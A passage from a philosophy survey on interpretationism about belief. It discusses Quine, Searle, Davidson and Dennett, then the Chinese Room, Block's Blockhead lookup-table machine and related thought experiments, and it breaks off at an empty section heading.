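Searle also argued that we couldn't even understand Quine's thesis if it were true, because we have to recognize a difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" to see what it claims. Quine could reply that the two expressions differ within English, since a rabbit can live for five years but a brief stage of one cannot. Quine compared reference to velocity. There is no answer to what a word refers to until someone chooses a background language, just as there is none to how fast a passenger is moving until someone says relative to what. In practice we stop asking when we reach our own language and take its words at face value.

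Searle thought a behaviourist had no right to stop there. If the face value of English words goes beyond the behaviour of English speakers, Quine has given up behaviourism. If it doesn't, the problem has moved to English. As he put it, "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy". He imagined two French speakers reporting John's English remark that there is a rabbit nearby. Henri says John mentioned a stage of a rabbit, and Pierre says he mentioned a part of one. According to Searle, both are wrong about what John said.

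*Objections to Quine and Davidson* calls this example facile, and the criticism is fair. French and English already have standard translations for "stage" and "part", so Henri and Pierre have each mistranslated a word. Quine's example is a complete rival translation manual, with changes throughout, in which no one could detect a mistake.

Gregory tries to explain why Searle is so sure of the fourth step. We could retranslate the whole of English into English, but it would be extremely tedious, so we always translate "rabbit" as "rabbit". Gregory thinks that Searle finds only this habit when he looks inward. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains Quine's view of reference in similar terms. For Quine, to claim that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits is only to claim that a good translation pairs it with our word "rabbit".

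Searle's way of putting the argument has a weakness. "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbit" would be true even if said by someone who used the word for undetached rabbit parts, because both occurrences would change meaning together. So my confidence in the sentence is no evidence about whether I mean rabbits or their parts. Searle needs the stronger claim that I am aware of what my thought is about, not just of which words I would use to report it. Gregory complains that Searle never says what this awareness consists in. But Gregory's own view is also hard to accept, because it implies that when I silently notice a rabbit on the lawn, nothing makes my thought about the animal instead of its parts.

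Hossein Khani thinks Searle underestimated how much he was asking Quine to give up. Quine was a behaviourist about language because he was a physicalist about everything and thought behaviour was the only physical fact relevant to translation. He had also said he was attacking the traditional notion of meaning, so we should expect his theory not to preserve it. Hossein Khani still thinks Quine needed to explain why we have a special authority about what we ourselves mean. He proposes an explanation, based on the work of P. F. Strawson and Ludwig Wittgenstein, that is neutral on whether there are facts about meaning.

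Quine's critics also have more than one possible response. Nimtz (2005) points out that Quine and Davidson both assume that facts about meaning depend on other kinds of fact. Someone who accepts Searle's fourth step could reject this assumption and treat meaning as basic, or keep it and add to the facts that meaning depends on. Searle adds facts about consciousness, which he thinks the brain causes.

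### Davidson on knowing what we mean

Davidson's interpreter may use a mental state, the speaker's holding a sentence true, so Davidson was not a behaviourist in Quine's sense. But he agreed with Quine that meaning must be available to an observer, and that different assignments of objects to a speaker's words could work equally well. Searle therefore used the same argument against him as against Quine. Searle thought that if the public character of language implies that nobody means rabbit as opposed to rabbit part, then what we mean cannot be wholly public.

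Davidson presented his own explanation of first-person authority at a conference in Switzerland in 1983. Suppose a woman sincerely says "The kettle is on". She and her listener both know that she holds this sentence true, so either of them will know what she believes if they also know what the sentence means. The listener has to work out the meaning and may get it wrong. The speaker is in a different position, because the best account she can give of the meaning is that her sentence is true if and only if the kettle is on. She also can't be wrong about her own meanings most of the time, because her words get their meaning from how she regularly uses them. If she used them at random, there would be nothing for anyone to interpret.

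On this account, a speaker has authority about what she means without inspecting anything inside her. This explains why we don't need evidence to know what we mean, but it doesn't establish the fact about meaning that Searle wants. Davidson could accept that the speaker knows what she means and still say that two translations of her words record the same facts in different ways. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson as saying that once Quine has weaned us off the myth of meanings, we can ask what stays the same across translations. Searle thought this left out something he knew about, because he considered a thought about a rabbit different from a thought about its parts.

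### Dennett's crossword

The argument extends from words to beliefs. Searle (2002), in *Consciousness and Language*, says that if Quine were right about meaning, the same would hold for intentionality generally. If nothing settles what I mean by "rabbit", nothing settles what the beliefs I express with that word are about. The argument therefore also applies to Dennett, who accepted that two interpretations of a person can conflict without either being the correct one.

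Dennett's view doesn't depend on Quine's, however. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) rejects the indeterminacy of translation but agrees with Dennett that beliefs can be indeterminate. He considers these views compatible because sentences have separately meaningful parts, which can make their meaning definite even when the content of a thought is not. If no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, he and Dennett both deny that one of the two attributions must be correct.

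Searle made a similar concession about dogs. Proust (2003), in a review of *Consciousness and Language*, quotes him as saying that a dog could have beliefs even if there were no correct translation of them into our vocabulary. So his argument doesn't require every belief to be translatable into our language. It concerns thinkers who know what they are thinking, and he believed there is always a fact about what they are thinking.

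Dennett thought serious conflicts between interpretations would be very rare. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he presents a small crossword he composed to have two complete solutions. Each clue fits two different words, and nothing makes one solution the right one. Such a puzzle is hard to make even on a small scale, and each extra clue makes it harder. He compares interpreting a person to solving an enormous crossword. Two equally good solutions are possible in principle, but we should not expect to find them.

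The need for crossing words to agree quickly rules out possible solutions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a four-by-four crossword has eight clues, ten words fit each clue, and two unrelated letters match about once in fifteen times. There are 10⁸ ways to choose the eight words, but the across and down words must agree in all sixteen squares. The expected number of solutions that arise by luck is therefore about 10⁸ ÷ 15¹⁶, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

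But Quine's rival translations come from deliberate adjustment rather than luck. A translator who prefers "rabbit part" to "rabbit" can adjust the translations of "same", "one" and "another" to fit, however much the speaker says. The crossword analogy therefore gives us reason to think that ordinary rival interpretations are rare, but it doesn't rule out the one Searle used.

Dennett's theory of real patterns gives him a better answer. An interpreter who ascribes beliefs about undetached rabbit parts needs all the extra adjustments and predicts nothing new. The rabbit interpretation is shorter, so it is the better description of the pattern. Searle could object that I don't compare the lengths of interpretations to find out what I mean. But interpretationism is a theory of what beliefs are, not of how people know their own. Someone might know immediately that she is thinking about a rabbit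 without knowing what that thought consists in, just as she can know immediately that there is water in her glass without knowing what water consists of.

### How much we know about our own minds

Dennett also distrusted Searle's appeal to what each of us knows. Uzai Junior and Coelho, in *Subjetividade e intencionalidade*, quote his complaint that Searle treats any theory that challenges our basic intuitions about consciousness as absurd. Dennett thought consciousness would remain a mystery until someone showed that one of these obvious intuitions was false.

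People make mistakes about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Proust concludes more generally that we are no better placed than an outside interpreter to say which of our beliefs and desires led us to act.

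Such findings don't weaken Searle's argument much. The shoppers were wrong about why they made their choice, but they knew they were choosing stockings. Searle thought that we know our own conscious states rather imperfectly. He only needed thinking about a rabbit to differ from thinking about its parts, and for us to be able to tell sometimes which we are doing. Dennett would have to show that we can be wrong about this too, or that an interpretationist can explain how we know it.

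### Water and H2O

Searle later turned from what a thought is about to how the thought presents it, which he calls its aspectual shape in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990). A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, perhaps because he has never heard of H2O or thinks it is a poison. The two desires differ in the aspect under which he thinks of the liquid. But the same liquid would satisfy both, so we can't tell them apart by looking at what he drinks.

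To test whether a man wants water but not H2O, an interpretationist will suggest offering him a bottle labelled "H2O". If he pushes it away and asks for water instead, the best interpretation is that he wants water and doesn't want H2O. We distinguish such desires this way in daily life. Searle thought that this test only postponed the difficulty, because the interpreter has to assume that the man understands "H2O" in a particular way, and Quine's problem arises again for that assumption. But Dennett can repeat that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the simplest sense of everything the man does. He and Searle again disagree about whether anything more than this could make an interpretation correct.

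### The Connection Principle

If aspectual shape comes from conscious thought, unconscious beliefs are a problem. A man who is fast asleep still believes that there is water in the fridge. Searle accepted this, and used it to argue for what he called the Connection Principle, in 1990 and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Some unconscious states, such as the sleeper's belief, are genuinely mental and not merely as-if.
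2. Every genuine state of this kind has an aspectual shape.
3. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described from the outside, do not amount to an aspectual shape.
4. While a state is unconscious, it consists only of facts about neurons.
5. So it can have an aspectual shape only through its power to produce conscious thoughts that have one.
6. So an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious.

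Searle used this conclusion against cognitive scientists who say that when we see or speak, our brains unconsciously follow rules that nobody could ever become aware of following. In his view, such cases involve only brain mechanisms and patterns of behaviour that are useful to the organism.

Defenders of a language of thought would reject the third premise. If the brain has one inner symbol for water and another for H2O, each with its own role in reasoning, the man's desire for water would differ in aspectual shape from a desire for H2O, whether or not he was conscious of either. Searle would answer that inner symbols need something to give them meaning, as the written symbols in the Chinese Room do.

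The third and fourth premises also make it hard to explain how unconscious states affect what we do. We might say that a man takes a certain route home because of an unconscious wish to avoid his brother. This explanation depends on his thinking of the person as his brother, but on Searle's view nothing in his head amounts to thinking of him that way while the wish is unconscious. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, concludes that Searle's argument is incompatible with unconscious mental causation.

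In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore attack the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. They say that Searle chooses consciousness only because he can't think of anything else that separates real intentionality from the imitation. He doesn't explain how consciousness gives a state its content, and they remark that without an explanation he might as well have chosen relative humidity or the time of day.

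The conclusion depends on what "in principle" means. Searle wanted to count a desire as mental even if an injury or repression kept it permanently out of consciousness, since the same brain state would be conscious in other people. One commentator on his 1990 article objected with an example from pronunciation. In many English accents, the "ng" in "singer" sounds different from the "ng" in "finger", and people extend the difference to new words. If they are told that to "bling" is to look under tables, they pronounce "blinger" like "singer". Speakers don't notice themselves applying a rule, but we can imagine people just like us who do notice it, and who are in the same brain state as we are when they apply it. By Searle's reasoning, our use of the rule would then be conscious in principle and so mental, which is what he wanted to deny. Proust adds that much of human learning cannot become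 conscious even in principle, yet still guides what people do.

Fodor and Lepore find a similar problem in the word "state". If the principle requires only that some state with the same content could be conscious, then a linguist who deliberately thinks about a rule of grammar satisfies it, and cognitive scientists have no reason to object. So Searle must mean that the same state could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt this because of words on the tip of the tongue. People who can't quite recall a word often guess its first letter and number of syllables, so some state connected with the word is already active. But that state has very different effects from consciously remembering the word, perhaps so different that the two could not be the same state.

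This objection is rather technical, and Fodor and Lepore admit that it counts against one formulation of the principle and leaves open whether content requires consciousness. The "singer" case is a more serious problem for the principle. Searle could reply that only connections possible in creatures like us count, but then he would have to explain why a permanently blocked desire is still mental.

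### Kriegel's division of labour

Even if the principle survives, it gives unconscious beliefs an odd status. In *John Searle*, Smith (1999) reads Searle as holding that they are only derivatively mental, through their power to cause conscious states. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel accepts that their content is derivative but holds that it comes from interpretation. In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), he argues that conscious states have their content by themselves, because what it is like to be in them includes their being about something. On his view, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter with all the relevant evidence would ascribe that content to it.

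Kriegel's view accepts part of Searle's position and part of Dennett's. On this view, my present thought about a rabbit needs no interpreter, while my belief that Paris is in France, which I hardly ever think about, has its content because of how it would figure in the best interpretation of me. Kriegel can also explain how interpretation gets started. If every state needed an interpreter to give it content, so would the interpreter's own thoughts, and so on without end. Kriegel ends the regress with the interpreter's conscious thoughts. Dennett would deny that there is a regress, since on his view the pattern is there whether or not anyone interprets it.

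Kriegel's view requires conscious experience to be definite enough to settle what a thought is about. Seeing red plausibly feels different from seeing green, but it is less clear that thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about all its undetached parts. The two thoughts may differ only in the words or images that accompany them. If so, conscious thoughts are as indeterminate as Quine said, and they can't give anything else a definite content. Searle's argument faces the same difficulty, because he also needs consciousness to settle what behaviour leaves open.

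### A creature with no conscious states

The positions differ most clearly over what Fodor and Lepore call an intentional zombie, a creature that has states with content but could not have conscious states. Suppose something behaves just as we do and talks sensibly about rabbits and water, but could never be conscious. On Searle's view, it has no beliefs, however well we can predict its behavior, because it could never be conscious. A person in a dreamless sleep has no conscious states either, but still has beliefs.

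For Dennett, a creature that behaved just like us but lacked consciousness would have whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. He doubted that such a creature could exist, but his theory of belief doesn't include consciousness as a further condition. Davidson's theory doesn't either, although he thought that only creatures with a language could have beliefs. The creature would meet that condition if an interpreter could understand its speech. Quine would describe its dispositions to speak and would deny that there are further facts about what its words mean, as he does for ours.

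On Kriegel's view, the states of a creature that is never conscious could have content, because an ideal interpreter could still ascribe it to them. But all of that content would be derived, like the content of our unconscious beliefs, so none of the creature's thoughts would be about anything in their own right. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that no such creature could exist, but they note that cognitive science doesn't need one, since the unconscious states it describes belong to people who are conscious at least some of the time.

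## Imagined cases of behaviour without belief

A creature that could never be conscious is a counterexample to interpretationism only for people who already think belief requires consciousness. Other critics have looked for cases that don't rely on any such theory. They describe something that behaves just as a believer would, and expect anyone who learns how it works to agree that it believes nothing. A convincing case would show that being interpretable as having a belief is not enough to have it.

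Most of these cases start from a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Passing means little if the judge is easy to fool. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the reply might be a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

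ELIZA is not a counterexample to interpretationism, because the intentional stance soon fails to predict what it says. Someone who thought ELIZA believed her father was timid would expect it to be surprised to hear that he tamed lions, but it would just produce another stock remark about fathers. The critics need a system that keeps behaving sensibly whatever anyone says to it.

### The Chinese Room

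Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. If the question is whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes back the Chinese for "no". He modelled the case on programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which could answer such questions even when the story didn't state the answer.

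Searle supposes that his answers eventually become as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that no computer could understand Chinese just by running the same program, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

This argument is about programs, which interpretationism doesn't mention, but the room also seems to meet the interpretationist's conditions for belief, at least in conversation. Someone outside can predict the next answer well by supposing that somebody inside believes the hamburger wasn't eaten. If nothing in the room has that belief, a system can be interpretable as believing something without believing it. Searle adds that he also answers questions about English stories. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones, so he infers that understanding can't consist in giving good answers.

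An interpretationist can agree with Searle that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. To interpret the man, we have to make sense of everything he does, and much of it shows that he has no idea what the Chinese says. If he received a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up the symbols, pass out a suitably alarmed reply and stay in his chair. But interpretationism does seem to imply that something in the room understands Chinese, because the answers make excellent sense as the work of someone who does.

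### The systems reply

Many of Searle's critics accepted that implication. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and the system as a whole understands the story. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors, and still understand no Chinese. Searle thought that the system wouldn't understand any either, since everything in it would be in the man.

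The last step doesn't follow, because something inside a man can have properties that he lacks. For example, his brain weighs less than two kilos. Some defenders of the systems reply said that a man who had memorised the rules would contain two subsystems, one that understood English and one that understood Chinese. Interpretationism supports this description, because we could make good sense of the Chinese answers by ascribing one set of beliefs and of the man's other behaviour by ascribing another, and the two sets would hardly influence each other.

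Searle thought the two subsystems were not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also complained that the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese was that the man could pass the Turing test, when the value of that test was the point at issue. This is a fair complaint against anyone who offers the systems reply as proof that the room understands. But Searle needs his case to be a counterexample, so he has to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and what the man knows about himself shows only that the man doesn't.

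In a related case, the connections between a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons have broken, and a tiny, extremely fast demon makes each connection in the right order. Searle thought she would obviously still understand Chinese, provided that the demon fully restored the powers of her brain. The demon needn't know any Chinese. So Searle accepted that a system can understand a language even if whoever operates it does not. His reason for denying that the Chinese room understands Chinese must then be that it lacks the powers of a brain, which we can't discover by imagining ourselves following the rules.

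### The exchanges of 1980 and 1982

Dennett (1980), one of twenty-seven commentators whose responses appeared with Searle's paper, called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump" in *The milk of human intentionality*, meaning a story that provokes intuitions through variations on one imagined case. He later grew fond of intuition pumps, but he recalled in Edge's *Intuition Pumps* that he first used the term to criticise Searle for not giving a proper argument. To test such stories, Dennett would "turn the knobs", changing one detail at a time to see whether the verdict stays the same (*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*).

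One such detail is the size of the program. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a person might not understand Chinese while "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" did. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter reprinted his paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* with a reply that misquoted "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". When Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, he accused them of fabricating the quotation. Dennett apologised for the mistake in a letter the magazine printed in June, but said it made no difference to their case. He suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and all its staff, a system that might well have powers that no single part of it has.

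Dennett also thought Searle was looking for understanding at the wrong level. In 1980 Dennett had written that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that "digest" was a convenient choice of verb, and that when a person enjoys a pizza, it would be foolish to search inside him for the part that enjoys it.

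Searle said he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but objected that neither the man nor the library has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. He later presented the argument as three premises: programs consist entirely of syntax, which is the manipulation of symbols by their shape; minds have semantics, or meaning; and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In a further exchange in 1995, Dennett quoted Searle's demand to know which premise Dennett rejected.

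An interpretationist can reject the third premise if it is supposed to cover a running machine that behaves sensibly. On her view, the machine's symbols get their meaning solely from the best interpretation of what it does with them. Searle had anticipated this answer in a footnote to his 1982 reply, where he said that Dennett couldn't get from syntax to semantics because he didn't believe that anything literally has intrinsic intentional states. Dennett later quoted the remark and agreed that he had never believed in such states. The three premises therefore won't persuade anyone who shares Dennett's view of meaning. The Chinese Room counts against that view only if we can see, without a theory of meaning, that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

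The 1982 exchange also contains a more direct argument about behaviour. In his review, Searle imagined a computer made of old beer cans, powered by windmills and running a simulation of thirst. At the end, a can pops up reading "I am thirsty". An interpretationist can easily dismiss this machine because it never looks for a drink. But Dennett reported that Searle had agreed in conversation that a program, even one running on beer cans, could in principle control all of a human body's activities.

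Dennett asked what the missing brain would have contributed beyond this control. Searle answered that the brain also causes mental states. Dennett argued that if this causal power is physical, it must have effects that other people could detect. Yet the power would make no difference to anything the person did, including what he said about his own mind. Dennett offered food as a comparison, saying that anything that keeps people from starving, helps them grow and tastes good is food, whatever it is made of.

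Searle replied that a robot run by beer cans could simulate human behaviour exactly and still have no mental states. He saw nothing strange in this, because a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed on different principles. The comparison doesn't help him much, because both locomotives really pull the train. If believing is like pulling, the robot really believes. His argument requires believing to be more like burning coal, which only the steam locomotive does, and he gives no reason to think it is. Dennett's argument is inconclusive too. The effects of understanding might be detectable in the brain, and understanding might cause what people say even if something else causes a robot to say the same.

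### Blockhead

Block imagines a machine with nobody inside it whose understanding might be in question. He begins with all the conversations that people could type in an hour, which are finite in number because English has finitely many words. A large team of programmers selects those in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. Later writers named the machine Blockhead.

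Block's imagined machine, Blockhead, gives sensible replies for an hour, whatever the judge says, by drawing on conversations its programmers wrote in advance. The programmers could in principle prepare for a longer test in the same way. If Blockhead makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and included it in that conversation. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, so if he is right, Blockhead has no beliefs either.

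Blockhead would perfectly imitate a thinker without thinking. Earlier objections to defining the mind by behaviour had not covered such a case. A good actor can behave as if he is in pain when he isn't, which shows that pain is not just a matter of behaviour. But it's hard to see how anyone could pretend to be able to think, because pretending takes thought.

Block argues that the method for making a machine that converses like a person could also produce a robot that behaves like one in every situation. Martians whose eyes worked like film cameras, sending their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots, could still be intelligent. The number of such pictures is finite, so the number of sequences they could see in a given time is also finite, and programmers could in principle list a suitable response to each.

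Blockhead's replies form a real pattern by Dennett's test, because a few pages about Aunt Bertha's opinions and habits would predict them and would be far shorter than a copy of the machine's tape. The case is therefore an objection to the central idea of interpretationism, that a sufficiently rich and predictable pattern of behaviour is all there is to having beliefs.

An interpretationist might reply that the beliefs belong to Blockhead's programmers. Block gives an example of apparent intelligence that comes from other people. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but he is only copying each one's moves in his game against the other. We could expose him by asking him to play an ordinary game, but no such test would expose Blockhead, because it has a sensible reply ready for everything. Block also notes that an identical machine could come into existence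 by a cosmic accident, without programmers, and would be just as unintelligent.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Blockhead would need an impossibly large memory. Consider exchanges of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Each of the 1,000 places can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so a table covering every exchange would need this many entries:

> 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁹⁹ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

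The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's estimate was lower because he counted only sentences that make sense. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English, assumed arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful, and allowed a hundred sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations.

Block suggested ways of making the machine smaller. The programmers could store only one reply to each remark, so that the tree branches only at the judge's remarks. If the judge types half of the 1,000 tokens, the tree needs about 50,000⁵⁰⁰ branches, or 10²³⁴⁹. They could also restrict the test to Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words. If the judge typed 500 words, there would still be about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ branches. Even if every atom in the universe could store one reply, the machine would run out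 of atoms once the judge had typed about 27 words.

Block thought that none of this mattered, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is, and he thought a merely logically possible case could refute such a view. He added that the machine might even be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit inside something the size of a human head. If our physics does rule it out, the laws responsible are about how much information matter can store, not about psychology. Human minds could work just as they do now in a universe with different limits on storage.

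Interpretationists might answer that they are not analysing the concept of belief. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes the same doesn't refute them. But chemists don't claim that looking and tasting like water is all there is to being water, whereas Dennett does claim that being predictable by attributing beliefs is all there is to having them. If Blockhead could exist under other laws of physics and would have no beliefs there, then having beliefs is more than being predictable in this way, even if the two always go together in our universe.

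The machine's impossibility does affect how we find out what has beliefs. No complete table of replies would fit in the universe, so anything we meet that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject is not relying on one. We can therefore learn something about what is inside it from its behaviour alone. Block pointed out that a machine built only to do as well as a distracted or bored person might manage with a smaller set of trees and some of ELIZA's tricks. But a persistent interpreter would eventually find gaps in its replies.

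We also have reason to distrust our intuitions about a machine so much larger than the universe. When we picture Blockhead, we probably think of something like a filing cabinet, just as Dennett thought Searle's readers were picturing a few pieces of paper. Block can reply that his verdict doesn't depend on the machine's size, because it only searches for matching strings no matter how long its tape is.

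### Peacocke's remote-controlled body

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks human but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do, given any past history and any present stimulation. The body might carry an umbrella on cloudy days and complain about the trains, and people who met it would interpret it just as they interpret each other.

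Because the computer uses a list, the case challenges the same claim as Blockhead. But it also raises the question of which system we should interpret, since the body is controlled from elsewhere. Distance between a body and what controls it can't by itself rule out beliefs. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), surgeons remove his brain and keep it in a vat in Houston, where it controls his body by radio while the body works in a tunnel under Tulsa. He plainly still has beliefs, wherever he is.

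We could also replace the computer with a human operator. Block mentions a two-way radio, which replies sensibly to whatever anyone says to it because there is a person at the other end. Nobody thinks the radio has beliefs. An interpretationist can explain this by treating the person and the radio as one system, whose best interpretation ascribes the beliefs to the person.

This explanation has a problem if the operator is playing a part. Suppose she is an atheist who makes the body go to church every Sunday and talk gloomily about hell. The best interpretation of the body by itself includes a belief in hell, but neither the body nor the operator has that belief. To avoid ascribing it to the body, an interpretationist needs a rule about which systems can have beliefs, and a natural one is that a system must contain whatever works out its behaviour. But nobody could tell just by watching the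 body whether it met this requirement.

An interpretationist can't avoid the problem by saying that the body doesn't really do anything. In a later article, Block points out that movements that count as throwing when they have one mental cause might, with another, be a dance to get rid of ants. So if our evidence is that the body is throwing a ball, we have already assumed that it has a mind. We have to start with its movements, which are the same as a person's would be.

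### Adding a condition on internal processing

The usual way to save the theory from these cases is to add a third condition to the biconditional:

> (c) S produces its behaviour through a suitable kind of internal processing.

Dennett proposed a condition of this sort in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati. It drew on a remark by the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought the task of intelligence was to prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Blockhead's table becomes 50,000 times larger with each token the programmers add to the conversation's length. On the amended view, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without such an explosion. Block says Dennett told him that this was his view.

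Block regarded the amendment as a surrender, because it accepts what he had set out to show, that two systems could behave in the same way in every possible situation although only one of them could think. He also thought that the condition would be hard to state correctly. Perhaps our brains only delay an explosion for long enough, in which case a strict rule would exclude us. A rule that allowed delay might include some version of Blockhead. The second worry seems slight, because a complete table would run out after a few dozen words and people can talk for years.

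Block's other machines are more troublesome because the work they have to do doesn't grow exponentially as they run for longer. One simulates all the particles in your body and uses the results to control a robot that acts as you would. To run for another year, it only has to keep solving the same equations. Another robot contains a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and gets the robot to make it. Block thought these machines were arguably unintelligent too, but admitted he hadn't given a full argument. An interpretationist could reasonably say that they have beliefs.

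Block also complained that the amendment was ad hoc, since only the counterexample had motivated it. Dennett's account of real patterns suggests a better-motivated version. When a woman learns that a bridge is closed, she takes another route, warns her neighbours and stops wondering why the road is so quiet. One change inside her affects all of this, and if she forgot what she had learned, all of it would change again. Erasing one entry in Blockhead's table would affect only one reply at one point in one conversation. An interpretation of a system is much shorter than a list of its behaviour. An interpretationist could therefore require that whatever makes it shorter correspond, at least roughly, to something in how the system produces that behaviour.

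Accepting this version of the condition would require Dennett to give up part of his original view, on which people have beliefs whatever produces the pattern in their behaviour. A discovery about the brain could then in principle show that people have no beliefs. Someone who knew everything about a system's actual and possible behaviour could still be wrong about whether it believed anything. But the condition requires neither neurons nor consciousness, and what a system believes would still depend on the best interpretation of it. Dennett's robot Sally, built to match Mary's behaviour by a different method, could still have Mary's beliefs as long as the method was not a lookup table.

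The alternative is to leave the theory as it was and accept that Blockhead has beliefs. Block considered what he would say if human beings turned out to process information as his machine does. He wasn't sure, though he thought he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent if the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us. But he compared the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. Common sense and psychology give excellent evidence that we don't work like Blockhead.

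### Why Block leaves room for thinking machines

Block objects that his machine's processing is too simple for intelligence, but his argument leaves open that behaviour produced in many other ways could be intelligent. He didn't claim to know exactly what richer processing would involve, though he thought it might include general methods for learning and solving problems. If engineers built a machine with such methods, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own although its parents helped to produce it. He also imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that they weren't intelligent.

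Block also applied this to the Chinese Room. He thought some systems in which people manipulate symbols would be intelligent, and that we can justify excluding others, such as the robot with the manual, if the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. On his view, we have to know how the room's program is organised before we can say whether the whole system understands Chinese.

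For Searle, the program's organisation makes no difference. His rulebook could contain any program, including one whose steps match the firings of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and the man could follow it without understanding a word of Chinese. So whether a language model resembles a lookup table matters a great deal on Block's view, but showing that the model is unlike one would not answer Searle's objection.

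### How far people share the verdicts

Most philosophers agree with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 67 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question about the Chinese Room accepted or leaned towards this view, and about 18 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view. The survey had 1,785 respondents, but only some of them received that question. It had no question about Blockhead or Peacocke's body.

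The result gives Searle only limited support. The question could have been about the man or the whole system, and an interpretationist can agree that the man doesn't understand. Someone can also accept Searle's verdict about the room but reject his conclusion about programs in general. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, thought the overwhelming majority of those who had discussed the argument still considered it wrong.

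Intuitions about such cases also depend on how we imagine them. Block once argued that a robot would have no mind if an army of people controlled it, each doing one small job. William Lycan replied that we should imagine ourselves shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing in somebody's sensory cortex. We would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem just as absurd that they could add up to an experience. Block admitted that this changed the intuition, and concluded that we should find out where an intuition comes from before we rely on it. Block traced his own verdict on Blockhead to the extreme simplicity of its processing. Searle's verdict on the Chinese Room comes from imagining himself as the man with the rulebook, who could not tell whether the larger system understood Chinese.

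## Circularity, causation and rationality as problems for the theory

An interpretationist who distrusts intuitions about locked rooms and lookup tables still has to explain three ordinary facts: people interpret one another, act because of their beliefs, and often reason badly. Critics have argued that interpretationism can't explain any of them. When a woman interprets her neighbour as believing that it is raining, for example, she forms a belief about him. If having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, her own belief seems to need an interpreter too.

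### The regress of interpreters

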